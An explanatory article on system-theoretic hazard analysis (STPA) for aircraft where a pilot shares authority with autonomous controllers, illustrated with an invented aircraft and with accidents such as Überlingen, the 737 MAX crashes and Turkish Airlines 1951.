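# Hazard analysis when several autonomous controllers share authority with a human pilot

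## What does it mean for several autonomous controllers to share authority with a pilot?

An airliner already has several controllers. The pilots fly it, an autopilot can hold its altitude and heading, and an automatic braking system can slow it after landing. Each machine mostly does a narrow job that the pilots set and monitor. Designers are now planning aircraft in which several machines choose their own actions, using written rules or a policy learned from data, while a human pilot also flies. Two or more controllers share authority over a part of the aircraft when they can give it the same command. Their combined commands can then cause harm, even if each command would have been reasonable alone.

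Hazard analysis is the search for such dangers before they cause an accident. The methods here treat an aircraft as a set of controllers that each give commands and receive information.

### The control loop

Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook teaches the hazard analysis method central to this subject, explain control using a room thermostat. The thermostat is the controller, and the air in the room is the process it controls. The thermostat's goal is to keep the temperature within some range. A sensor supplies feedback, and the thermostat responds with control actions, such as turning on the hot air. It chooses these actions using a control algorithm, a rule that works from a process model, which is the thermostat's internal representation of the room. This model may be a single number, or it may include the temperature outside.

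A pilot fits the same description. Engineers call a person's process model a mental model, and a pilot's training, procedures and experience take the place of the algorithm. The pilot's model has to hold far more than the thermostat's, including speed, height, weather, the automation's current mode and what the other controllers are doing. But both the pilot and the thermostat act on their models, so if the model is wrong, a good rule will produce a bad command.

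Poor feedback can make a controller's model wrong. Leveson and Thomas report a case from Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz, in which the pedals of a flight simulator kept breaking although the same pedals lasted well in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator's software left out the dip, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. Stronger pedals would have treated only the symptom, because the fault was in the feedback loop between the simulator and the pilot.

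### From one autopilot to several controllers

With an ordinary autopilot, the control loops are easy to follow, and the pilot has only one machine to understand. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) describes the human as setting the goal, supervising and intervening, while the autopilot only controls the aircraft. Commands go from the pilot to the autopilot to the aircraft, and feedback returns along the same path.

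Two human pilots working together agree on roles, hand tasks over, keep each other informed and step in when the other misses something. Kopeikin and colleagues call this collaborative control, and list projects that would extend it to machines: single-pilot airliners, urban air taxis, and crewed aircraft flying with uncrewed ones. Few such systems had reached service in safety-critical fields when Kopeikin completed *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, in early 2024. Much of what analysts know about them therefore comes from studying designs, with little accident history to check it against.

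The rules for approving aircraft come from the older arrangement. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) finds that the US regulations and the industry standards supporting them consistently treat the aircraft as a tool and the pilot as responsible for using it safely. One regulation requires equipment to behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and to let the crew intervene. A pilot can meet that responsibility with one autopilot by learning what it does. With several controllers that decide for themselves, the pilot would have to predict what they do together, which is much harder.

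Leveson and Thomas give a sensible reason for sharing authority. In a strict chain of command, every order passes through the controller in the middle, which adds delay, and the chain fails if that controller does. Controllers that act in parallel can respond immediately, and it may be worth letting any of several operators stop a dangerous operation without asking permission. But each controller may leave a job to the others, or act on a wrong guess about what the others will do.

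One death they recount shows that controllers can conflict over even a simple mechanism. A maintenance worker on a military aircraft engaged a mechanical lock to hold the bomb bay door open while he worked in its path. Meanwhile, people in the cockpit commanded the door to close. The lock held, and the command stayed pending for several hours. When the worker released the lock, the door closed and killed him. The worker and the people in the cockpit both had control of the door, and the aircraft had no way to reconcile their conflicting inputs.

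### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Safety engineers distinguish losses from hazards. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a destroyed aircraft or a failed mission. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss in the worst environmental conditions. Two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum separation are in a hazardous state, even though most such encounters end harmlessly. A thunderstorm is not a hazard in this sense because designers cannot control the weather, and being airborne is not one because an aircraft has to fly to be useful.

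Older methods of hazard analysis focus on component failures. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers ask how each component could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they link failures into chains that end in an accident and estimate the probability of each chain. Leveson and Thomas accept that this worked well enough for electromechanical machines. But it depends on components behaving the same way together as they do apart, and on failures being random events with a known rate. Neither condition holds reliably for software or people.

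*An STPA Primer* (2013) distinguishes component failure accidents from component interaction accidents. In Leveson and Thomas's account, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander was a component interaction accident, because the legs, sensors and software all worked as designed. The sensors on the lander's legs were meant to detect touchdown, but they also produced a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected that signal, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements. The software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

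A software safeguard can also block a command when the pilot needs it. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the runway by directing engine thrust forwards. Opening them in flight is dangerous, so the Airbus A320's software keeps them shut until it detects a landing. *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) describes the test for a landing as at least 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. In one landing outside normal conditions, the software did not open the reversers until 9 seconds after touchdown, despite the pilots' command. The aircraft ran off the runway, crashed and caught fire.

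A Tupolev's landing in Moscow in 2012 is a closer example of the problem of shared authority. In Leveson and Thomas's account, a soft touchdown in a crosswind did not trip the weight switches on the landing gear, so the thrust reversers stayed shut. The pilots expected them to open as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. That power instead pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment. Each command made sense given the model behind it, but the software's model had the aircraft still in the air and the pilots' model had the reversers open. These accident summaries are only a paragraph each, and full investigations usually name more causes, but a list of broken parts would have missed the causes given here.

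Leveson's STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a general account of why accidents happen. It treats safety as a control problem, in which an accident happens when the controllers together fail to keep the system within safe limits. A broken part is one way for that to happen, so STAMP includes the causes that older methods find and adds others.

The controllers can be people, and they need not be aboard the same aircraft. Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, applies STAMP to a 1994 accident in which two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The sky was clear, the pilots were highly experienced, and the identification and radio equipment was apparently working, but the fighter pilots did not know that the helicopters were there. The command that ran the helicopters and the command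 that coordinated air operations communicated poorly. An officer who had been a key link between the Army and the Air Force had left, and nobody had taken over his duties.

### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure based on STAMP that engineers can follow before anything has gone wrong. Leveson and Thomas teach it using the example of an aircraft's wheel brakes, which the flight crew can operate directly or leave to an automatic system called the autobrake.

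The analysts define the purpose of the analysis by deciding which losses to prevent, where the system's boundary lies, and which hazards could lead to those losses. For the brakes, one hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. A more specific version is that it does not slow enough after landing.

**Modeling the control structure** means drawing a diagram of who can command whom. In *Introduction to STPA*, Thomas (2020) arranges the diagram for an aircraft by authority, with air traffic control at the top, followed by the flight crew, the automation, and the physical aircraft. Commands point down and feedback points up. An arrow means only that a channel exists, and analysts don't assume that the recipient will obey the commands sent along it. The diagram alone can reveal some flaws, such as a component that can receive conflicting commands from several controllers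 and has no way to detect or resolve the conflict.

**Identify unsafe control actions.** For every command in the diagram, the analysts ask when it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four types, which the autobrake illustrates:

- The controller does not give the command. The crew has armed the autobrake, but it does not brake as the aircraft rolls out after landing.
- The controller gives the command when it should not. The autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff.
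- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The autobrake waits too long after touchdown.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long. The autobrake lets go before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

An entry is useless unless it states the circumstances of the command, because the same brake command is necessary on landing and dangerous on takeoff. Each entry also names a single controller as the source of the command, which is important when there are several controllers.

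The analysts now **identify loss scenarios**, which describe possible causes. Some scenarios explain why a controller would act unsafely. On a wet runway, for example, the wheels may skim over the water and turn too slowly, so the autobrake's process model still shows the aircraft as airborne and the autobrake never brakes. Others explain why a safe command might have no effect. For example, the autobrake may send the right command after an earlier command has switched the brakes to a mode that bypasses the autobrake.

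The results become design requirements, the simplest being that the autobrake must not brake during a normal takeoff. STPA is a worst-case method and does not estimate likelihood. An unsafe action stays on the list even if a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard may fail.

### A pilot and two learned controllers

The running example is an invented small passenger aircraft with a human pilot, P, on board. A route controller, R, chooses altitudes and headings that will bring the aircraft to its destination with charge left in the battery. A traffic-avoidance controller, A, keeps it away from other aircraft. R and A are both learned, meaning their developers trained them on data instead of writing their rules by hand. P, R and A can all command the aircraft to climb or descend.

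Air traffic control is at the top of the control structure and gives P clearances by radio. P is next, and can set R's destination and switch R or A off. R and A are on the same level below P, and they can't command each other or communicate directly. The flight control system is at the bottom and moves the aircraft's control surfaces. It receives climb and descent commands from R, A and P, whose control stick bypasses both machines. All three receive the aircraft's height and rate of climb, but the rest of their information differs.

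| Controller | Uses climb and descent to | Also receives | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, the pilot | Fly the cleared route safely | Radio calls, the view outside, a display summarising R and A | The full data behind either machine's choices |
| R, the route controller | Save time and battery charge | Wind forecasts, battery state, the planned route | Positions of other aircraft |
| A, the traffic-avoidance controller | Keep the minimum separation | Positions and speeds of nearby aircraft | Wind forecasts, battery state, the planned route |

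Suppose the aircraft is level at 3,000 feet and another is approaching at the same height. A commands a climb while R commands a descent, because R's forecast has a weaker headwind lower down. Either manoeuvre, begun in time, would avoid the other aircraft. If the flight control system averages the two commands, or follows each in turn, the aircraft stays near 3,000 feet and doesn't gain the vertical separation that either manoeuvre would have provided.

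An analyst who considers the controllers one at a time could easily judge both commands safe. Plain STPA can catch the conflict, but this depends on the analyst thinking of that pairing. The analyst can include R's descent in the context of A's climb, and Leveson and Thomas list conflicting commands among the causes to look for in the last step. Kopeikin and colleagues argue that STPA needs more guidance to cover such interactions systematically, and the extensions of the method search for unsafe combinations of actions directly.

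The example leaves open who has authority. Authority over a command means having both the permission and the technical ability to give it. P's ability to switch A off doesn't imply that P should be able to overrule A in the last seconds before a collision. In present-day aircraft, it is already unclear which controller ranks above the other. Pilots are required to follow instructions from the collision-avoidance system TCAS. Leveson and Thomas point out that TCAS therefore controls the pilots in some respects, while the pilots choose its settings. Responsibility, the duty to answer for the outcome, may rest with P even when R or A gave the command.

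When the flight control system receives conflicting commands, such as a climb and a descent at the same time, its response amounts to a rule, even if nobody chose that rule deliberately. Always favouring A would settle the encounter at 3,000 feet, but A's command would also prevail when its data about the traffic were wrong.

The three controllers can also hold different models of the same situation. If the aircraft starts to climb on A's command, R receives only a change of height, which its policy may treat as a disturbance to correct. P may attribute the climb to R and look for a reason in the weather. Sending all three the same data would help only if they interpreted it the same way. Leveson and Thomas take an example from Bartley and Lingberg of the US Federal Aviation Administration, in which one aircraft computer signals to others that the flaps are extended. The signal could mean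 that the flaps have reached their first set position, that they have left the "up" position, or that the pilot has moved the lever. The flaps can take 5 to 10 seconds to reach the first position, and after a hydraulic failure they may not move at all. An engineer could switch the signal from one meaning to another, changing how every system that uses it behaves, without altering the document that defines the interface between them.

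## How do conflicts between controllers lead to accidents?

In the invented aircraft, A commands a climb while R commands a descent. The crew of a Russian airliner faced the same conflict over southern Germany in 2002, when an onboard computer commanded a climb and a controller on the ground told them to descend. Investigators reconstructed the resulting collision to the second from flight recorders, cockpit recordings and radar. Such accident reports are the best evidence of how controllers can cause a crash together even when each follows a sensible plan.

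### Überlingen: two plans to avoid one collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was taking cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. One air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), describes how little help he had. His colleague had gone to rest, which management had tolerated for years on quiet nights. Maintenance work had removed the visual warning of converging aircraft from his screen and shut down the main telephone lines. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus on a different radio frequency at a neighbouring desk, and he tried seven times to reach its destination airport on a faulty backup telephone.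 Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the aircraft collided. They tried eleven times to telephone Zurich but never got through.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks the radio signals of nearby aircraft and needs no equipment on the ground. At that height, it warns of traffic about 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach and instructs the crew to climb or descend at about 35 seconds. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. TCAS cannot move the controls, so a pilot has to disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre. The system is designed on the assumption that this happens within five seconds.

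The last 50 seconds went as follows:

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic; the copilot is out of his seat | Has not yet warned either crew |
| 43 | The captain orders a descent while the controller is still speaking | | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | The descent begins; TCAS issues "climb" | TCAS issues "descend"; the pilot starts down within two seconds | Finishes the instruction |
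| 29 | The crew is discussing the two instructions | Descending | Repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | Descending | TCAS issues "increase descent" | |
| 13 | No reaction to the Boeing's call | Reports a "TCAS descent" by radio | Has turned to the Airbus and does not hear the call |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb"; the descent continues | Descending faster | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

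All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

Each person involved lacked information that another had. The Tupolev's crew had followed the Boeing on their TCAS display for two minutes and could see its lights, but nobody can judge another aircraft's height by eye on a dark night. A copilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS "says climb". The captain, an instructor supervising the pilot at the controls, answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second instruction ended that conversation. The controller then told the crew that the Boeing was ahead and to the right when it was ahead and to the left, so the captain searched the wrong part of the sky.

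On the Boeing, only the commander could have heard the controller tell the Tupolev to descend. His own TCAS instruction came in the last second of that message, and the BFU thinks he probably never took in what the message meant for him. The controller's radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, and no automatic link showed him what TCAS had advised, so the Boeing's crew had to tell him by radio. They called as soon as the frequency was free, but by then he considered the problem solved and had changed desks.

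Either plan would probably have worked if both aircraft had followed it. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the original TCAS instructions would have separated the aircraft safely. The controller acted late, and the aircraft were already closer than the rules allowed when he finished speaking. But the Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time the paths crossed, so the Boeing would have passed more than 1,000 feet above it if it had stayed at 36,000 feet. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev followed the controller and the Boeing followed TCAS, so both descended.

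TCAS could reverse its instructions, swapping the climb and the descent, but only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two aircraft were both descending, less than 100 feet apart in height, so the computers only strengthened their original instructions. Eurocontrol found that a modification that already existed would have produced a reversal and enough separation, provided the Boeing's crew obeyed it.

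The rules did not make clear whether the Tupolev's captain should follow TCAS or the air traffic controller. His airline's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but it also described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions, and one of its tables labelled the response to "climb" a recommendation. International documents left the choice to the pilot. The BFU counts the descent against TCAS as an immediate cause of the accident and the contradictory rules as a systemic one. It also assumes that the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not already told them to descend. The controller had started speaking seven seconds before the TCAS instruction. Without a clear priority rule, the crew's choice seems to have depended largely on which instruction came first.

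### The 737 MAX: one surface and two opposed commands

The pilots at Überlingen could hear both conflicting instructions, but the pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents had to counteract software that their manuals had not originally mentioned.

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at an aircraft's tail. Tilting it pushes the nose up or down, and at a large enough angle it can overpower the elevators, the hinged surfaces that a pilot moves with the control column. Boeing gave the MAX the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off, so a pilot was always flying by hand when it acted. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

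A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switch on the control column, which also moved the stabiliser back. But if the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again. One activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. Short presses of the switch reversed only part of that movement, so the stabiliser ended each cycle further out of position even though the pilot was correcting in the right direction.

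Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018. Indonesian investigators found that the left angle-of-attack sensor, which mechanics had fitted the day before, read about 21 degrees too high. At takeoff, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of an imminent stall, in which the wings lose most of their lift. The two pilots' displays also showed different speeds and heights. Once the crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS, an automatic trim system, began to lower the nose. The captain trimmed it back up more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose nose-up inputs were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

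The same aircraft had flown with the same faulty sensor the previous evening, and MCAS had also repeatedly lowered the nose on that flight. That crew used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, trimmed by hand with a wheel, and landed at Jakarta. With the motor disconnected, MCAS could no longer move the stabiliser, which ended the conflict between controllers even though nobody had diagnosed the sensor.

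Using the cutout switches did not save Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Boeing had by then told airlines about the danger, and the crew used the switches. But MCAS had already tilted the stabiliser, and the aircraft was flying so fast that air pressure on the tail prevented the pilots from turning the trim wheel by hand. Near the end, the flight recorder shows the electric trim working again and two brief nose-up inputs from the pilots. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again and the aircraft went into its final dive.

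On both flights, MCAS followed its rule correctly for the sensor reading it received. Its nose-down command could have helped if the reading had been true. The pilots' commands were also right, because the aircraft was not close to a stall. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and counter it promptly. They did counter it, at least on the Lion Air flight, but MCAS restarted after five seconds and repeated the movement many times. The accidents led to the worldwide grounding of the MAX and to changes in how the United States certifies aircraft.

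### Turkish Airlines 1951: two machines and two heights

MCAS acted against the pilots. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, two automated controllers acted on different height readings, which makes it the most similar of these accidents to the invented aircraft with controllers R and A.

During an approach to land, a Boeing 737-800's autopilot and autothrottle split the task of controlling the aircraft's path and speed. The autopilot raises or lowers the nose to keep the aircraft on the glide path, the sloping line down to the runway. The autothrottle adjusts the engines to hold the speed the pilots selected. Each depends on the other, since raising the nose without adding thrust slows the aircraft.

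A flight from Istanbul crashed into a field 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport on 25 February 2009, killing nine of the 135 people on board, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the accident to one of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing a radio signal's reflection from the ground. The first officer was flying from the right-hand seat, and the autopilot on that side received the correct height from the right altimeter. The autothrottle normally used the left altimeter and would switch to the right only if the left registered a fault. During the approach the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet but registered no fault, and the investigators never found out why.

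Just before touchdown, the autothrottle is supposed to cut the engines to idle. Its software entered this landing mode when four conditions held:

- The radio altimeter read less than 27 feet.
- The flaps were extended beyond 12.5 degrees.
- The autothrottle was in a mode that controlled speed.
- The aircraft was neither holding a selected altitude nor moving to capture one.

At 2,000 feet, only the last condition still kept the engines from going to idle. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft onto its approach so close to the runway that it was above the glide path, so the crew selected a descent of 1,400 feet per minute to reach the path from above. This selection ended the altitude hold, and the autothrottle moved the thrust levers to idle.

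Nothing looked wrong at first, because an aircraft that has to lose both height and speed would have its engines near idle anyway. The aircraft met the glide path at about 1,300 feet. The autopilot then kept it there by raising the nose further and further, while the autothrottle left the engines at idle. No automatic system was now maintaining the speed, and the pilots did not know that they had to do it themselves.

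The crew had several clues. Both pilots' displays showed the word "RETARD", the name of the landing mode. The captain's display showed −8 feet, and the landing gear warning had sounded several times much earlier in the approach. The captain had remarked on the radio altimeter, and so had the safety pilot, a third pilot aboard to observe because the first officer was still in training on the route. But neither their manuals nor their training explained that a bad reading from the left altimeter could cut the thrust while the right autopilot was flying. The speed fell below the selected 144 knots at about 750 feet. At 126 knots the frame around the speed reading changed colour and began to flash. During those seconds the crew was busy with the landing checklist, and the safety pilot was dealing with messages to and from the cabin crew. The airline's procedures required them to abandon the approach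 if they had not finished such preparations by 1,000 feet.

The stall warning came at about 460 feet, and in the next few seconds the controllers began to oppose one another directly. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward. The captain then took over the controls, which the Board assumes interrupted the first officer's push. The autothrottle, still engaged, immediately moved the levers back to idle. One of the pilots disconnected it three seconds after the warning began, but the levers stayed at idle until a pilot pushed them fully forward six seconds later. The aircraft had already stalled, and it was too low to recover, with only about 350 feet remaining.

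Boeing and the Board disagreed about how much to expect of pilots in such a situation. In 2004, Boeing's safety review board had discussed two flights on which the landing mode engaged at 2,100 and 1,200 feet because of negative altimeter readings. After a statistical analysis and simulator tests, it concluded that there was no safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to step in. Boeing also objected to writing an emergency checklist for the fault, because a checklist has to start from a failure the crew can identify, and no alert identified this one.

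The Dutch Safety Board replied that Boeing could reasonably have seen the danger and should have told airlines and pilots about it. Boeing was right that other crews had met the same fault and landed safely, including two shortly before the accident. But those two crews never reported the fault, because it did not reappear on the ground or on the return flight, so the problem stayed hidden. Relying on pilots is also hardest to justify on this kind of approach, where the crew had a reason to expect low thrust and was too busy to check. Speed was below the selected value for 24 seconds before the stall warning, and none of the three pilots corrected it.

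The Board names poor monitoring of speed and pitch among the causes. *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), which the Board commissioned, classes the accident as an "automation surprise", meaning that the automation did something its operators did not expect. The two descriptions are compatible but suggest different remedies. Poor monitoring calls for stricter discipline or a louder warning, while an automation surprise calls for pilots to learn how one altimeter affects the engines, or for engineers to remove that dependence.

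### A refused command and a missing one

Two other accidents show separately mechanisms that acted together in the Turkish crash. Thomas (2020) outlines both accidents in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Primer and Mini-Tutorial* but warns that the outlines leave out many factors.

A Learjet 60 was taking off from Columbia, South Carolina, on 19 September 2008 when a tyre burst. The crew decided to stop and commanded reverse thrust. But the burst tyre had damaged the sensors on the landing gear, so the computer's process model wrongly indicated that the aircraft was in flight. The computer did not carry out the pilots' command and increased forward thrust instead. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and four of the six people on board died.

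The A320's software, described earlier, only delayed reverse thrust, whereas the Learjet's software produced forward thrust instead. Thomas points out that the control system worked as its designers intended.

Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a sea wall just short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, and three passengers died. Neither the pilot nor the autothrottle had commanded the thrust the aircraft needed. The aircraft was too high on its approach, so the pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle switched to HOLD, a mode that leaves the levers where they are. When the aircraft later sank below the glide path, the pilot raised the nose to slow the descent. In Thomas's analysis, the pilot expected the autothrottle to add thrust, but it stayed in HOLD.

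Because of how the systems were linked, switching off both pilots' flight directors (the displays that show a pilot where to steer) while the autopilot was off would have ended HOLD and let the autothrottle control speed again. The pilot flying asked for them to be off, and the other pilot answered "okay", but one flight director stayed on. The pilot flying had no indication of this, and no adequate way to tell whether the autothrottle would respond until it failed to.

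### Sorting the accidents

Controllers give opposed commands when they drive the same part of an aircraft in opposite directions, as MCAS and the Lion Air captain did. In an overlap, two controllers take on the same job without coordinating, as TCAS and the Zurich controller did. The two controllers' actions can cancel each other out even though either would have been enough alone. In a gap, a necessary action goes undone because each controller leaves it to another, as happened with thrust on the Asiana flight.

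Controllers' commands can oppose each other, overlap or leave gaps. Any of these can happen because a controller gave or withheld a command based on a false model. Every accident here involved at least one false model.

| Accident | How the commands combined | An important false model | Automated controllers involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen, 2002 | Overlap, leading to opposed instructions for the Tupolev | The air traffic controller's: the Boeing is staying level | Two TCAS computers, one on each aircraft, which coordinated with each other |
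| Learjet 60, 2008 | Opposed commands for thrust | The computer's: the aircraft is in flight | One |
| Turkish 1951, 2009 | A gap in control of speed, then opposed commands for thrust | The autothrottle's: the aircraft is about to touch down | Two, the autopilot and the autothrottle |
| Asiana 214, 2013 | A gap in control of speed | The pilot's: the autothrottle will add thrust | One in active control, the autothrottle, with its mode tied to other systems |
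| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Opposed commands for the stabiliser | MCAS's: the aircraft is close to a stall | One |

The mechanisms need different remedies. A priority rule could settle opposed commands for the stabiliser or the thrust levers, but if MCAS had ranked above the pilots, the previous evening's crew could not have saved the Lion Air aircraft. A priority rule cannot fix a gap, because there is no pair of commands to rank. On the Turkish flight, the autopilot moved the tail surfaces and the autothrottle moved the thrust levers, and only their combined effect on speed was dangerous. An analyst who looked for conflicts only where two controllers in the control structure command the same component would have missed this danger.

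Little of the evidence in the table concerns several automated controllers on one aircraft, and Turkish 1951 is the only clear example. At Überlingen the two machines gave consistent advice, and the problem came from a human controller who did not know what it was. The Learjet and MAX accidents required only one automated controller. Adding controllers creates more pairs that can conflict, and P, R and A already make three pairs. These accidents can't be used to estimate how often such conflicts do harm, because investigators choose cases that ended badly. The faulty altimeters on other 737s show that the same conflict can pass without injury and often without a report.

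These accidents are also limited as evidence about machines like R and A because every automated controller in them followed written rules. Investigators could therefore list the exact conditions that set the Turkish autothrottle to idle, and Eurocontrol could run the TCAS logic again to see what it would have advised if the crews had acted differently. A learned policy has no such list of conditions, and even its developers may find it hard to predict its response to an unusual combination of inputs. The accidents are good evidence that controllers with different information can produce dangerous combinations of commands, since that depends on the commands and not on how the controllers arrived at them. However, they do not show what a learned controller would do once the conflict had begun. If a pilot pushed the other way, A might repeat its climb command as persistently as MCAS repeated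 its trim, give way after one attempt, or respond in a way no engineer would have specified.

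## How is authority divided and handed over, and who stays responsible?

Control of the thrust levers changed hands several times in the last seconds of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, in a sequence no designer had planned. To find such problems in a design, an analyst needs terms for how controllers hold, share and pass on authority. Kopeikin and colleagues define seven dimensions that describe how controllers relate to one another, and nine dynamics that describe how they work together during a flight.

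### How the controllers are arranged

The seven dimensions work like the entries on a form, which an analyst can fill in for any pair or group of controllers. For R and A, the route and traffic-avoidance controllers of the invented aircraft, the form might look like this:

| Dimension | Possible values | R and A |
|---|---|---|
| Types of controllers | Two humans, a human and a machine, two machines | Two machines |
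| Hierarchical structure | Supervisor and subordinate, peers, a mix | Peers |
| Behavioural intent | Cooperative, mixed motives, adversarial | Cooperative overall, but with different goals |
| Connectivity | Global, local, disconnected | No direct link |
| Information exchange | Active messages, passive observation, none (each predicts the other) | Passive: R receives the change of height that A causes |
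| Roles and responsibilities | Prescribed, dynamic, ad hoc | Prescribed |
| Developmental origins | Designed together, or meeting in the field | Designed together, if one company built both |

The entries for P and A would differ, because P is human, supervises A and has a display summarising what A does. The last row can determine which remedies are available. A company that makes both R and A could give them a private link. But the collision-avoidance computers on two passing aircraft may come from different makers and have no contact until they are within range, so they can coordinate only in ways that a common standard has already fixed.

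### Nine dynamics

Kopeikin and colleagues draw each dynamic as a small diagram of controllers around a process. The definitions below describe these diagrams and apply them to P, R and A.

Cognitive alignment is the extent to which controllers' process models agree where their work overlaps. In the encounter at 3,000 feet, A's model includes an approaching aircraft and R's does not, so descending is a good choice based on R's information alone. The models don't have to match completely. R could do its job without knowing the other aircraft's speed or heading, provided its model showed that A had started an avoidance manoeuvre.

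In lateral coordination, controllers on the same level coordinate their actions without going through a supervisor. The two TCAS computers over Überlingen did this when they chose opposite directions. R and A have no link, so P has to carry any information between them. Adding a link would also add ways to fail. Suppose each machine is programmed to withdraw its own proposal when it receives a message from the other. If A proposes a climb and R proposes a descent in the same second, both withdraw and the aircraft stays level.

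Controllers mutually close control loops when one supplies a command or feedback that another's loop depends on. A can command a climb, which takes electrical power, but R's choices determine how much charge is left at each point of the flight. A doesn't receive the battery state, so if R has planned to arrive with a small reserve, A may command a climb that the battery can't sustain, even though both machines have followed their policies exactly.

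Shared authority, such as P, R and A have over a climb, can lead to conflict or, less obviously, to nobody acting. For example, P sees the traffic and waits for A, while A's policy keeps it from acting because P has just touched the stick. Shared authority can also arise when two parties each delegate something to the same crew. *Delegation for authority and autonomy* (2014), a conference paper that models how people and machines assign work to one another, uses a case inspired by Überlingen. In it, an aircraft receives a clearance from air traffic control and an opposing instruction from its onboard traffic system.

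In a transfer of authority, one controller gives up a command and another takes it on. A bad handover can leave two controllers holding the same command, or none. For example, P presses a button to give R control of altitude and lets go of the stick, but R does not engage because the aircraft is too far from the planned route. Until P notices, no controller is holding the altitude. Even when the transfer succeeds, the new controller may lack the previous one's skill and knowledge, as when the captain handed over to the first officer on Lion Air 610.

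Dynamic authority means that the commands a controller may give change with the circumstances, without anyone handing over authority deliberately. When the Lion Air crew retracted the flaps, they unknowingly gave MCAS authority over the stabiliser. On the invented aircraft, designers might let A command altitude only while it predicts a loss of separation. Once A's climb removed that prediction, A would lose its authority and R would resume its descent. A would then predict a loss of separation again, and the aircraft could alternate between climbing and descending.

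In a dynamic hierarchy, the ranking of the controllers changes. Suppose P outranks A except in the last 20 seconds before a predicted collision, when A's command prevails. P concludes that A's traffic data are wrong and tries to switch A off with 19 seconds to go, but the rule makes the switch ineffective. The switch has worked for P before, so P may well mistake its failure for an electrical fault.

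Dynamic membership means that controllers join or leave the group. P can end a conflict between R and A by switching R off. But R was also tracking the charge needed to reach the destination, and P takes over that job only if P remembers that R was doing it. A liaison officer's departure left a similar gap before the Black Hawks were shot down.

Dynamic connectivity means that links between controllers appear and disappear. If A loses the signal giving the positions of nearby aircraft, it detects no traffic to avoid and issues no commands. Unless the display shows the loss, it looks the same to P as when no aircraft are nearby. The telephone line between Karlsruhe and Zurich was one such lost link on the night of the Überlingen collision.

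These categories overlap. For example, when P switches R off, both the membership and the authority over the route change, with that authority passing to P. The overlap does little harm because analysts use the list as a set of prompts. Kopeikin later used it this way to look for the causes of unsafe combinations of commands.

### What designers are planning

To see how common the dynamics are, Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions between controllers from the aerospace literature. Some were already in service, such as drone light shows, formations flown by human pilots, and automatic systems that keep an aircraft from hitting the ground. Others were still plans or prototypes, such as drone swarms, crewed aircraft flying with uncrewed ones, and a ground station that helps a lone airline pilot. One entry was a pair of computers running ACAS X, a newer family of collision-avoidance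 systems. In the control hierarchy, each computer is below its own flight crew and both crews are below air traffic control, while the two computers coordinate laterally.

Each of the nine dynamics was planned or in use in at least one system. On average, systems that had not reached service showed more of them than systems that had. In structure, the planned machine systems resembled human teams more closely than the fielded ones did in some respects and less closely in others.

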